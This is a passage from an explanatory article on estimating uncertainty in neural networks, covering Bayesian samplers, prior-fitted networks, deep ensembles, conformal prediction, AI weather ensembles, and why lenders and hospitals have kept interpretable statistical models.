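| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, photographs | 22 million | Loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
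| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, text | 218 million | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English | 4.20 | 4.40 |

For the first two networks, the comparison is with an ensemble, which is a demanding standard. The gains are mostly in the probabilities rather than in accuracy, as one would hope from a better treatment of uncertainty. The gains also depend on the sampler. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), the source of both results, reports that two older samplers with the same tuning budget did not match the new one.

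For the 73-million-weight network, the baseline is *stochastic weight averaging*, a single network whose weights are averaged over the last stretch of training. The sampler comes from Paulin, Whalley and colleagues' *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024). Their tests on clothing, hair colour and chest X-rays compared ensembles of equal size, and sampling still improved calibration clearly and accuracy slightly. Sampling took 40 passes through the data after 20 of training, which tripled the total number of passes.

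Paulin and colleagues sample near the trained solution rather than from the full posterior, though. They add a term that pulls the weights back towards that solution and forbid large departures from it. They acknowledge that the result may be far from the posterior of the whole network, and they run several chains from different solutions to compensate. Samplers that aimed at the whole posterior did worse on the clothing images. The method works well, but this is only indirect evidence for the posterior that Bayes' rule defines.

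Duffield and colleagues took Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, and trained only its last attention layer further on science textbooks, once in the ordinary way and ten times in parallel with a sampler. The models then had to supply the last word of 100 scientific statements, in English and in a Samoan translation. The AUROC measures how well their uncertainty separated the two languages. The ordinary model scored 0.80. The ten sampled models together scored 0.90 on total uncertainty and 0.95 on the epistemic part alone, so two thirds of the gain came from averaging ten models and one third from splitting the uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble of ten might have achieved some of this gain too, but the comparison does not include one.

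The gain came with a rise in the English loss from 4.20 to 4.40, which means that the typical probability for the correct word fell by about 18%. Telling Samoan from English is also easy compared with spotting an unusual loan application that has all the normal fields.

Small differences in such tables may also be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues repeated each of their experiments 50 times on small data sets. In the worst case, an ordinary network that predicts its own variance, tested on bicycle rentals, had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of its average in a single run. Scores for dropout and variational inference mostly varied less between runs.

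Sommer and Rügamer concede that most uses of sampling so far involve millions of weights, and that sampling billions is out of reach for most practitioners. For large language models they recommend sampling only a small subset of the weights, and they say the benefit for open-ended text is unclear. Prediction is a bigger obstacle than training because each stored set of weights needs its own pass. Even with the work spread over ten processors, a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to make a prediction as a single network does. They also accept that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged on a large network within a realistic amount of computation.

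Sampling only some of a network's weights may miss important uncertainty. Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to a small set of weights added to Phi-2, a pre-trained language model. When they trained those weights on data sets of different sizes, the uncertainty stayed flat. They think pre-training on an enormous amount of text had already removed most of the variation. A lender could not use such an estimate to tell whether the model has seen enough loans of a certain kind.

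### Networks that learn to predict like a Bayesian

A *prior-fitted network* avoids the posterior over weights altogether. Its weights are fixed, like those of an ordinary network, but its training teaches it to turn a whole data set into a posterior predictive. The best-known example is TabPFN, which works on tables of the kind that lenders keep. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe the procedure:

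1. Write a program that generates random data sets. This program is the prior. The first TabPFN used random causal models and random Bayesian neural networks.
2. Generate a data set and hide the outcomes of some of its rows.
3. Show the network the complete rows together with the inputs of the hidden ones, and train it to predict the missing outcomes.
4. Repeat this with millions of data sets, then freeze the weights.
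5. To use it, feed in a real table of past cases and a new case. One pass through the network gives the predictive distribution, with no further training.

The lender with 200 repaid loans shows why this works. Let the program draw a default rate from the Beta(1,49) prior, simulate 201 loans at that rate and hide the last one. In some of these data sets, all 200 visible loans are repaid. Among those, the hidden loan defaults in one case out of 250. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the network does best by answering 0.4% whenever it sees 200 repaid loans, and that is the posterior mean. Nobody had to apply Bayes' rule or compute an integral. In general, for visible data $D$ and a hidden case $x^*$, the expected loss of an answer $q$ is

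$$-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x^*,D)\,\ln q(y\mid x^*,D),$$

which is lowest when $q$ equals the posterior predictive under the program's prior.

The output is therefore guaranteed to be exactly the posterior predictive for that prior only with unlimited synthetic data sets, a large enough network and perfect training. Real training is finite, so the output is approximate, and a network with only one set of weights gives no measure of the approximation error. If a lender's table is unlike those the program tends to generate, the network extrapolates as any other network would.

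The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the prior suits the problem. Baesens and colleagues stress that calibration holds only for tasks that the prior describes adequately, and that borrowers and their defaults may differ a good deal from synthetic ones. For example, if the program draws each row independently, the network is never trained on a recession that makes many borrowers default together. It will then treat a year with few defaults as strong evidence of safety, just as the simple Beta model does. A lender who uses Stan can add a correlation between borrowers to the model, but one who uses TabPFN would have to train a new network on a new prior.

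Most of the computation is in the initial training, which the developer does once. The first TabPFN could handle only 1,000 rows and 100 inputs, because its computation grew with the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3, from 2026, can handle a million rows with 200 inputs. It was among the strongest methods on average in Baesens and colleagues' credit-risk benchmark.

Some newer versions train partly or wholly on real tables to try to capture patterns that synthetic tables lack. This may well improve predictions, but the prior is then whatever the network learned from those tables, and nobody can write it down for a lender or regulator to examine.

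## Can networks give reliable uncertainty without Bayes?

Many practitioners estimate a network's uncertainty without a prior. Some train several networks and see where their predictions differ. Others measure a trained network's errors on new data, or train a network to output a probability distribution over outcomes.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a short recipe:

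1. Use a proper scoring rule as the training loss. Cross-entropy already is one.
2. Start five networks of the same design from different random weights.
3. Train each network separately on all the training data, in a different random order.
4. Average the five predictions.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data so that the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and random starting weights already made the networks differ enough. On ImageNet, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the cross-entropy from 0.96 to 0.81. Adding five more only reduced these to 18.7% and 0.79.

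When the outcome is a quantity, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble of $M$ networks is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

Users commonly interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. If five networks predict that a borrower will pay 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days late, each with a standard deviation of 5 days, the ensemble's variance is 25 + 8 = 33 and its standard deviation is 5.7 days.

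The lender's tiny network shows why disagreement between trained copies can reveal an unfamiliar case. Its weight $w$ has no effect on the fit, so training leaves it at its random starting value. Suppose five copies start with $w$ at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For an applicant with debts of twice their income, which is within the range of the data, all five give a default risk of 73%. For an applicant with debts of ten times their income, they give 99.99%, 99.6%, 88%, 18% and 0.7%. The average is 61%, and the spread shows that the data do not determine this applicant's risk.

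But if all five copies start between −0.1 and 0.1, each gives a risk above 99.9% at a ratio of 10. They agree, even though the training data contain no more information about such applicants than before. The range of starting values acts like a prior, although engineers choose it to make training work, not to express a belief.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The predictions became less confident as the ensemble grew, whereas Monte Carlo dropout stayed very confident about some letters. The networks' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. So an ensemble can miss an unfamiliar case that resembles a familiar one. A loan application from an unusual trade may be such a case, since it has all the normal fields. Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles had a lower median calibration error than temperature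 scaling on distorted photographs.

Averaging also has a small guarantee. The Brier score of the averaged prediction equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two networks give a default risk of 10% and 90%, and the borrower defaults. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The averaged prediction of 50% scores 0.25, which is lower by the variance of 0.16. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño, calls this perhaps the ensembles' most important property. The guarantee holds however bad the networks are, so it doesn't ensure calibration, and the best member may still beat the ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the ensembles' advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

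### The dispute over whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their ensemble method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models is right and spreads weight across them only until there is enough data to identify it. An ensemble combines models, which can help even if none of them is right.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that deep ensembles do not differ from Bayesian averaging in this way. With enough data, the members of a deep ensemble converge as a posterior does. With less data, they come from separate regions of good weights, while many Bayesian approximations explore only one region. On this view, an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods that are called Bayesian.

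Adding members does not make the approximation exact, so *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense. Suppose the good weights form two regions, and the posterior gives one of them 90% of the probability because it is much wider. If random starts lead to each region equally often, even a very large ensemble will be split about evenly between them. This may matter little in practice, since ensembling methods that converge to the posterior have not beaten the naive version.

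Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that an ensemble is exactly Bayesian if the prior may be learned from the data. Their procedure picks a prior, of any shape, that makes the observed data most probable. Such a prior puts all its probability on the weights that fit best. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose networks each fit the data as well as possible is one such posterior.

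The proof is sound, but it shows how little is guaranteed by calling a method Bayesian. For the lender with 200 repaid loans, the same procedure would put all the prior probability on a default rate of zero, the kind of estimate that Bailey called suicidal. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is arguably too strong. They also note that infinitely many priors satisfy the theorem, which doesn't identify the one that yields the best uncertainty. An ensemble doesn't provide uncertainty that follows from assumptions stated beforehand.

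### What a larger network can match

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement between networks adds anything to the uncertainty estimates of single networks. They measured uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the disagreement between its members plus their average uncertainty. If two networks predict default risks of 10% and 90%, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty. If both predict 50%, the total is again 0.5, but none of it comes from disagreement.

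Their ensembles disagreed more on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, as earlier work had found. But the difference nearly vanished among photographs on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The disagreement therefore added little information beyond the networks' own uncertainty. In a simpler model with exact Bayesian inference, the variance was still higher on unfamiliar data after a similar adjustment.

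They also compared an ensemble of four ResNets with a single network four times as wide. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a newly collected one. The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single small ResNet for much the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. More generally, an ensemble did as well on shifted data as expected of a single network that matched it on familiar data.

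The shifted photographs in these tests showed the same kinds of object as the training data, so the results don't contradict the experiment with letters, where every class was new. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. But they warn against trusting disagreement between an ensemble's members as a measure of uncertainty when there are no outcomes to check it against.

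*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) explains part of this for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If these networks have more weights than training cases and almost no penalty on large weights, the average of infinitely many of them gives the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide network. Disagreement among the networks measures how far a network of limited width tends to be from the infinitely wide one. This is generally not the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, which a Gaussian process measures. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, whose earlier layers also learn, but they behaved similarly in a test on Californian house prices.

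Five networks take five times as much computation to train and use as one. Some versions reduce this by sharing most of the weights between members, but the members can then be too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members of one such method, BatchEnsemble, were nearly identical.

### Conformal prediction

An ensemble has no guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction adds one to any model and, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts it, needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version. Suppose a network predicts how many days late a borrower will pay, and the lender has held back 999 past borrowers from training. For a 90%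 target, the lender follows four steps:

1. Choose an error score, here the difference in days between the prediction and the outcome, ignoring its sign.
2. Calculate the score for each of the 999 borrowers.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 8.4 days.
4. For a new borrower, report every outcome within 8.4 days of the prediction.

With $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

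The guarantee follows from ranking the new borrower's unknown score among the other 999. If the 1,000 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This holds regardless of the network's quality, but a useless network produces intervals too wide to be useful.

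The error score determines how informative the intervals are. With the score above, every borrower gets an interval of the same width. If the lender divides each error by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, the intervals become wider where the networks disagree. A Bayesian model can also supply the score. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, these sets are the smallest possible on average if the Bayesian assumptions hold, and they keep their 90% coverage even if the assumptions fail.

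### Who gets the errors

The guarantee holds on average over all borrowers. Suppose 90% of them are salaried and 10% are self-employed, and prediction errors are normally distributed in each group, with standard deviations of 4 and 20 days respectively.

| | Share of borrowers | Coverage with one cutoff of 8.4 days | Cutoff needed for 90% in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 90% | 96% | 6.6 days |
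| Self-employed | 10% | 33% | 32.9 days |
| All | 100% | 90% | |

The lender's intervals are right 90% of the time overall, as promised, but two thirds of those for self-employed borrowers are wrong. Separate cutoffs solve the problem for groups that the lender has thought of and has enough held-out cases for. Angelopoulos and Bates note that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of borrower.

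An average guarantee can be useless for rare events. If 2% of borrowers default, a prediction set that always contains only "repays" is right 98% of the time, so it meets a 90% target while missing every default. The lender could calculate a separate cutoff from the scores of past defaulters, but a 90% target requires at least nine of them. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so every set has to include "defaults".

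The guarantee also fails when new cases are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. If the self-employed grow from 10% to half of all borrowers, overall coverage falls from 90% to about 64%, even though the network is as accurate for each group as before. A recession that doubled every error would have a similar effect. The lender would keep reporting "90%" until it had enough new outcomes to detect the mistake.

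### A Bayesian reading of the guarantee

The guarantee of 90% coverage is an average over all the held-out sets the lender might have drawn, so the true coverage for the set it did draw can be higher or lower. With 999 held-out cases, true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With only 99, the typical range widens to about 83% to 95%.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, ask instead how large the expected loss could be, given the held-out cases in hand. Sort the $n$ observed losses from smallest to largest, $\ell_{(1)},\dots,\ell_{(n)}$, and add the largest loss that could ever occur, $\ell_{(n+1)}=B$. The expected loss on new cases is then at most about

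$$L^+=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)},$$

where the $U_i$ are random weights that add up to one. They are the shares of future cases that fall between neighbouring observed losses. Nobody knows these shares, but their joint distribution is the same for every continuous distribution of losses. The bound therefore holds for any prior over loss distributions that is compatible with the data, and the user doesn't have to choose one.

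The mean of $L^+$ is $(\ell_{(1)}+\dots+\ell_{(n)}+B)/(n+1)$. Ordinary conformal prediction controls only this mean, keeping it at or below the target. In the lender's case, the loss is 1 if the interval misses and 0 otherwise. With the 900th score as the cutoff, the mean is exactly 10%, but the probability that $L^+$ is below 10% is only about one half. A lender who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage should use roughly the 915th score instead.

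Snell and Griffiths tested this on photographs that each contain several objects, with a limit on the share of objects that the prediction set misses. Over 10,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary method exceeded the limit 43.76% of the time and theirs 5.11% of the time. Their sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 objects instead of 2.93. The ordinary method's results were consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average, but a hospital that calibrates a system once might well have assumed that the limit would hold for that calibration.

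The bound can be very cautious when data are scarce. In a simulation with ten held-out cases and a limit of 0.40, the average risk was 0.18. The method also requires a known maximum loss and new cases from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Because it limits only the average loss over all new cases, it would hardly help the self-employed borrowers.

### Weather models that output distributions

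Weather forecasters have long estimated uncertainty by running a physics simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and measuring the spread of the results. Neural networks can now produce such ensembles directly. Training a network to output a single map by minimising squared error is not enough, because it learns to predict averages. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of an island, the average track runs over the island.

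*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that generates one possible future for the weather at a time. Given the two latest weather maps, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until it has a plausible map for 12 hours ahead. It then feeds the new map back in to predict the next 12 hours. A 15-day forecast repeats this process 30 times and takes 8 minutes. Starting from different noise gives another possible future. GenCast was more skilful than the leading physics-based system, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

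ECMWF's own AI ensemble learns from a proper scoring rule. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained it on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Lower scores are better. The first term favours forecasts close to the outcome. The second prevents the network from always giving a single best guess. Suppose a temperature forecast has the right average and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees:

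| Spread of the forecast (standard deviation) | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1.60 |
| 1 degree | 1.22 |
| 2 degrees | 1.13 |
| 4 degrees | 1.31 |

The score is best when the spread matches the error. In practice, developers estimate the score from a few ensemble members, which favours ensembles that are too narrow. The usual correction for this bias gives a two-member ensemble a perfect score whenever one member is exactly right, however wrong the other is. Lang and colleagues therefore used a version that removes only most of the bias.

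Their model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in the medium range. Its raw forecasts were also better several weeks ahead, but the two models were about equal once each was corrected for its systematic errors. Much of the longer-range advantage therefore came from having less bias, and forecasters can also remove bias by other means.

A better score doesn't show that the spread is right. An overconfident ensemble with typical errors of 1.8 degrees and a spread of only 1.2 has an expected CRPS of 1.05, which is better than the score of the well-matched ensemble in the table. Forecasters can check the spread directly by taking all the days when it was about 2 degrees and seeing whether the ensemble average missed by about 2 degrees. A grid operator who plans reserves around the bad end of the forecast needs that check as well as the overall score.

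*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes FGN, a later Google DeepMind model that combines several networks trained on the CRPS and also produces ensembles of cyclone tracks. The CRPS assesses each place separately, but the model still learned how weather in different places varies together. This matters to the owner of many wind farms for the same reason that shared errors matter to a lender with many loans.

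The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind's cyclone model in the 2025 season, when the model's track forecasts proved very accurate. People still issue the official forecast. An emergency manager can't tell from a good record on tracks whether 90% of storms stay within the model's 90% range.

### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Extra cost | When conditions change |
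|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Random starts lead to different answers where data are lacking | A Brier score no worse than the members' average | About five times the training and prediction | Usually better than one of its members, but can be unanimous and wrong |
| Conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with held-out ones | Average coverage, with any model | Held-out cases and a little arithmetic | The guarantee lapses |
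| Network trained on a scoring rule | Plenty of past cases that resemble future ones | None with limited data | One run for each possible future | Depends on new outcomes and retraining |
| Bayesian model | A prior and a likelihood | Coherence, and correct error rates if the model is right and data are plentiful | Low for small models, very high for large networks | Depends on the prior and the form of the model |

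A lender can combine these methods, for example by training an ensemble on a proper scoring rule and using its spread in a conformal error score. The choice also depends on the decision. Kiyani and colleagues proved that prediction sets suit someone who wants a guaranteed minimum result. Someone who weighs average costs needs probabilities instead.

Conformal prediction has the clearest advantage over Bayesian methods, because its guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. Bayesian models are better when data are scarce and the prior is defensible. With 20 repaid loans and no defaults, for example, an ensemble would have no examples of default to learn from, and there would be no data for setting a conformal cutoff for defaulters. A lender could still make a reasonable estimate of default risk by using a prior based on experience elsewhere.

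None of the four methods can detect from the inputs alone that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. If borrowers with the same income and debts become riskier, every method keeps giving the old answer until defaults appear in the data.

### Why weather is easier to check than loans

A global weather model makes forecasts for thousands of places every day, and the outcomes are known within about two weeks. Developers can train it on decades of records and test it on later years. The records are imperfect because a model's estimates fill the gaps between observations. Even so, developers can tell within a season if an ensemble's spread is too narrow for ordinary weather, though checking it for rare extremes takes much longer.

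A loan may take years to default or be repaid. If a group's stated risk is 2% but its true risk is 3%, a lender needs about 800 loans for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Telling a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 4,000. Both figures assume that the loans are independent, but borrowers share an economy, so a lender with a million loans and one recession in its records has only one example of how a recession affects defaults.

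The lender's decisions also remove part of the evidence. A lender who refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 4% never learns how many of them would have repaid, whereas a weather forecaster sees whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

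## Why have banks, insurers and hospitals kept to interpretable statistical models?

Hospital records have the same gap as a lender's, because they show how patients fared under the treatment they received but not how those patients would have fared under another. In the 1990s, an American research project rejected its most accurate models because of this gap.

### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression. On one data set, the neural networks had an AUROC (the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a survivor) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, though on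 another the gap was only about 0.02.

They did so because of a less accurate model that people could read, a set of if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

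The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as training without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The next step was a clinical trial, which would have exposed patients to that risk.

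The logistic regression model had the same error about asthma, but the researchers could see its negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

### Why error bars would not have helped

Write $t$ for the treatment a patient receives. A model that predicts death from a patient's condition alone estimates

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=\sum_t P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},t)\,P(t\mid\text{asthma}),$$

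which is an average over the treatments that doctors chose. Suppose 98% of asthmatic patients went to intensive care, where 4.6% died, and 25% of the remaining 2% died at home. The average is 5%. If 11% of all patients died, asthma looks protective.

The 95% interval around the 5% narrows from about ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 asthmatic patients to ±0.14 with 100,000, but a doctor considering sending an asthmatic patient home needs the 25%. With more data, a Bayesian posterior and the predictions of a deep ensemble would both concentrate around 5%. Conformal prediction would keep its coverage as long as doctors went on treating patients in the same way. The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 had error bars from refitting it on 100 resamples of the data, and it still showed a lower risk for patients with asthma.

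All of these methods would be working correctly, because 5% is the right answer for some purposes. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatic patients under the usual care. It is an error to use the same number to decide what care a patient should get.

### Finding errors by reading the model

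The 2015 model was a *generalised additive model*, which extends logistic regression by replacing each straight line with a curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Caruana and colleagues also added a few terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can read each curve $f_j$ as a graph of risk against one input, such as age, and redraw it.

The graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients got care sooner. In a later summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the 1990s network had learned the chest pain pattern too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about it. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data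 contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had recorded every normal value as zero.

This is good evidence that readable models help people find errors, but the reader must know enough to recognise them. Any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, whereas a false pattern in an obscure blood test might look plausible. Correcting the weight for asthma also takes judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients treated at home from whom to estimate a better one. If the model has a related input, such as wheezing, the weight for that input may still reflect part of the false pattern after someone edits the weight for asthma.

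### Giving reasons to refused applicants

Lenders have a legal motive that hospitals lack. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses an application must give the applicant an *adverse-action notice* that states the specific main reasons or offers to provide them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

A scorecard makes the notice easy to write. Suppose the pass mark is 110 points and an applicant has 82. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each item with the average among people who barely passed, a method that the official commentary on the rule accepts:

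| Item | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 | 42 | −37 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 24 | −12 |
| Debt relative to income | 35 | 28 | +7 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 18 | +12 |
| Total | 82 | 112 | −30 |

A lender using a points-based scorecard would explain a refusal by citing the applicant's missed payments and short time in the job. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on every other input, so there is no list of points to compare. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) cites earlier findings that these estimates can change materially after a small change in the data or the sampling procedure. Two almost identical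 applicants might then receive different reasons for the same refusal.

Kanziga and colleagues also examined a compromise, in which boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) correct the output of a scorecard. They calculated how much of each person's prediction came from the correction. In survey data from four East African countries, the share of people for whom this was above 30% was 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in urban ones, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among those with more schooling. The people with the least experience of banks would therefore get the decisions that are hardest to explain. The data recorded whether people had a bank account, not whether they repaid loans, so the pattern may differ for real credit decisions.

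A lender can explain a decision that is still unfair. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. With a logistic regression that had no access to sensitive attributes, the approval rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group was 0.67 times that of other applicants. With a neural network, the ratio was 0.58. Corrections designed to reduce the gap raised the ratio to about 0.85. Alcarva found the problem by comparing outcomes between groups, which works equally well for interpretable and opaque models.

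### Audit, small data and habit

Banks also have to convince people who didn't build the model. Under what American supervisors call "effective challenge", independent experts examine a model critically and have the standing to get it changed. An expert can go through a scorecard's twenty coefficients in an afternoon and ask why one has the wrong sign, but has to judge a neural network mostly by tests of its outputs.

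Some institutions have good reason to use simple models because their data sets are small. By a common rule of thumb, a logistic regression needs at least ten defaults for each coefficient, so a lender with 20 defaults can estimate about two coefficients. But small data sets do not explain the pneumonia decision or the scorecards of banks with millions of customers. The version of the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues reused has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and the neural networks had already done better than logistic regression on it.

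The evidence for habit comes mainly from dates. Kanziga and colleagues trace statistical credit scoring to 1941 and say that logistic regression had become the industry's default by the 1990s. Random forests did not exist when the pneumonia project began, and boosted trees were not yet in common use. Most lenders therefore adopted scorecards without comparing them with modern networks. They already had software built for scorecards, and staff and supervisors who were used to them, so a new method had to be enough of an improvement to justify the change.

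Fear of liability is another plausible reason, but it is harder to document. Caruana and colleagues describe the choice made 20 years earlier as an effort to "do no harm" and do not mention lawsuits.

Surveys show that many firms now use more complex methods, though mostly for other tasks. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used some form of AI, but that they rated only 16% of their uses as highly important to the business. Nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used. A survey of 193 American car insurers, published in 2022 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, found that 70% were using or exploring machine learning for claims, compared with 27% for setting prices. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI, and neither measures how many loan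 decisions come from each kind of model. Kanziga and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nothing had yet displaced logistic regression in regulated consumer lending.

### How far was uncertainty a motive?

If lenders had wanted to measure how little they knew about an unusual applicant, the standard scorecard would have been a strange choice. Its makers sort each input into a few bins and give bin $k$ a *weight of evidence*,

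$$\mathrm{WoE}_k=\ln\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B},$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of repaid and defaulted loans in the bin, and $G$ and $B$ are the totals. They then fit one coefficient per input by maximum likelihood. Suppose 980 of 1,000 loans were repaid and 20 defaulted. Borrowers with no missed payments account for 800 of the repaid loans and 8 of the defaults, which gives a weight of 0.71. With ten times as many loans in the same proportions, the weight is again 0.71. The applicant's score therefore doesn't reflect how much data lies behind it.

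The output may not be a usable probability at first. The version Kanziga and colleagues describe gives defaults and repayments equal total weight during fitting. In this example, that would turn a typical applicant's 2% risk into about 50% until someone corrects the scale on held-out data.

Kanziga and colleagues attribute the success of logistic regression to its probability outputs, its interpretable coefficients and regulators' acceptance of scorecards. Only the probabilities relate to uncertainty, and neural networks output those too. The person who approves a loan does not usually see the scorecard's standard errors, and most scorecards are not Bayesian.

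Uncertainty does matter to the people who supervise banks. They have mostly dealt with it by adjusting a model's output, whatever the model.

### American bank guidance

For 15 years, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) was the main American reference on how banks should control their models. It described all models as uncertain to some degree and suggested three responses: making well-supported "conservative" adjustments to the output, relying less on the model, or using it only alongside others. For example, a bank might plan for defaults of 3% when its model predicts 2%. This is a reasonable way to protect against large losses, but the size of the adjustment comes from judgement rather than a posterior, and it carries no guarantee about error rates.

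In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which has no comparable passage on model uncertainty. In the attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies mention adjusting output only for models that no longer perform as expected and for models bought from vendors. They still advise users to understand a model's limitations and to supplement its output with other analysis.

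Both versions say that more complex models carry more risk, and the new one recommends testing them more rigorously. A bank can therefore save work by choosing a simple model, even if it isn't worried about uncertainty. The new version doesn't apply to some simple methods at all, because its definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical theory behind them.

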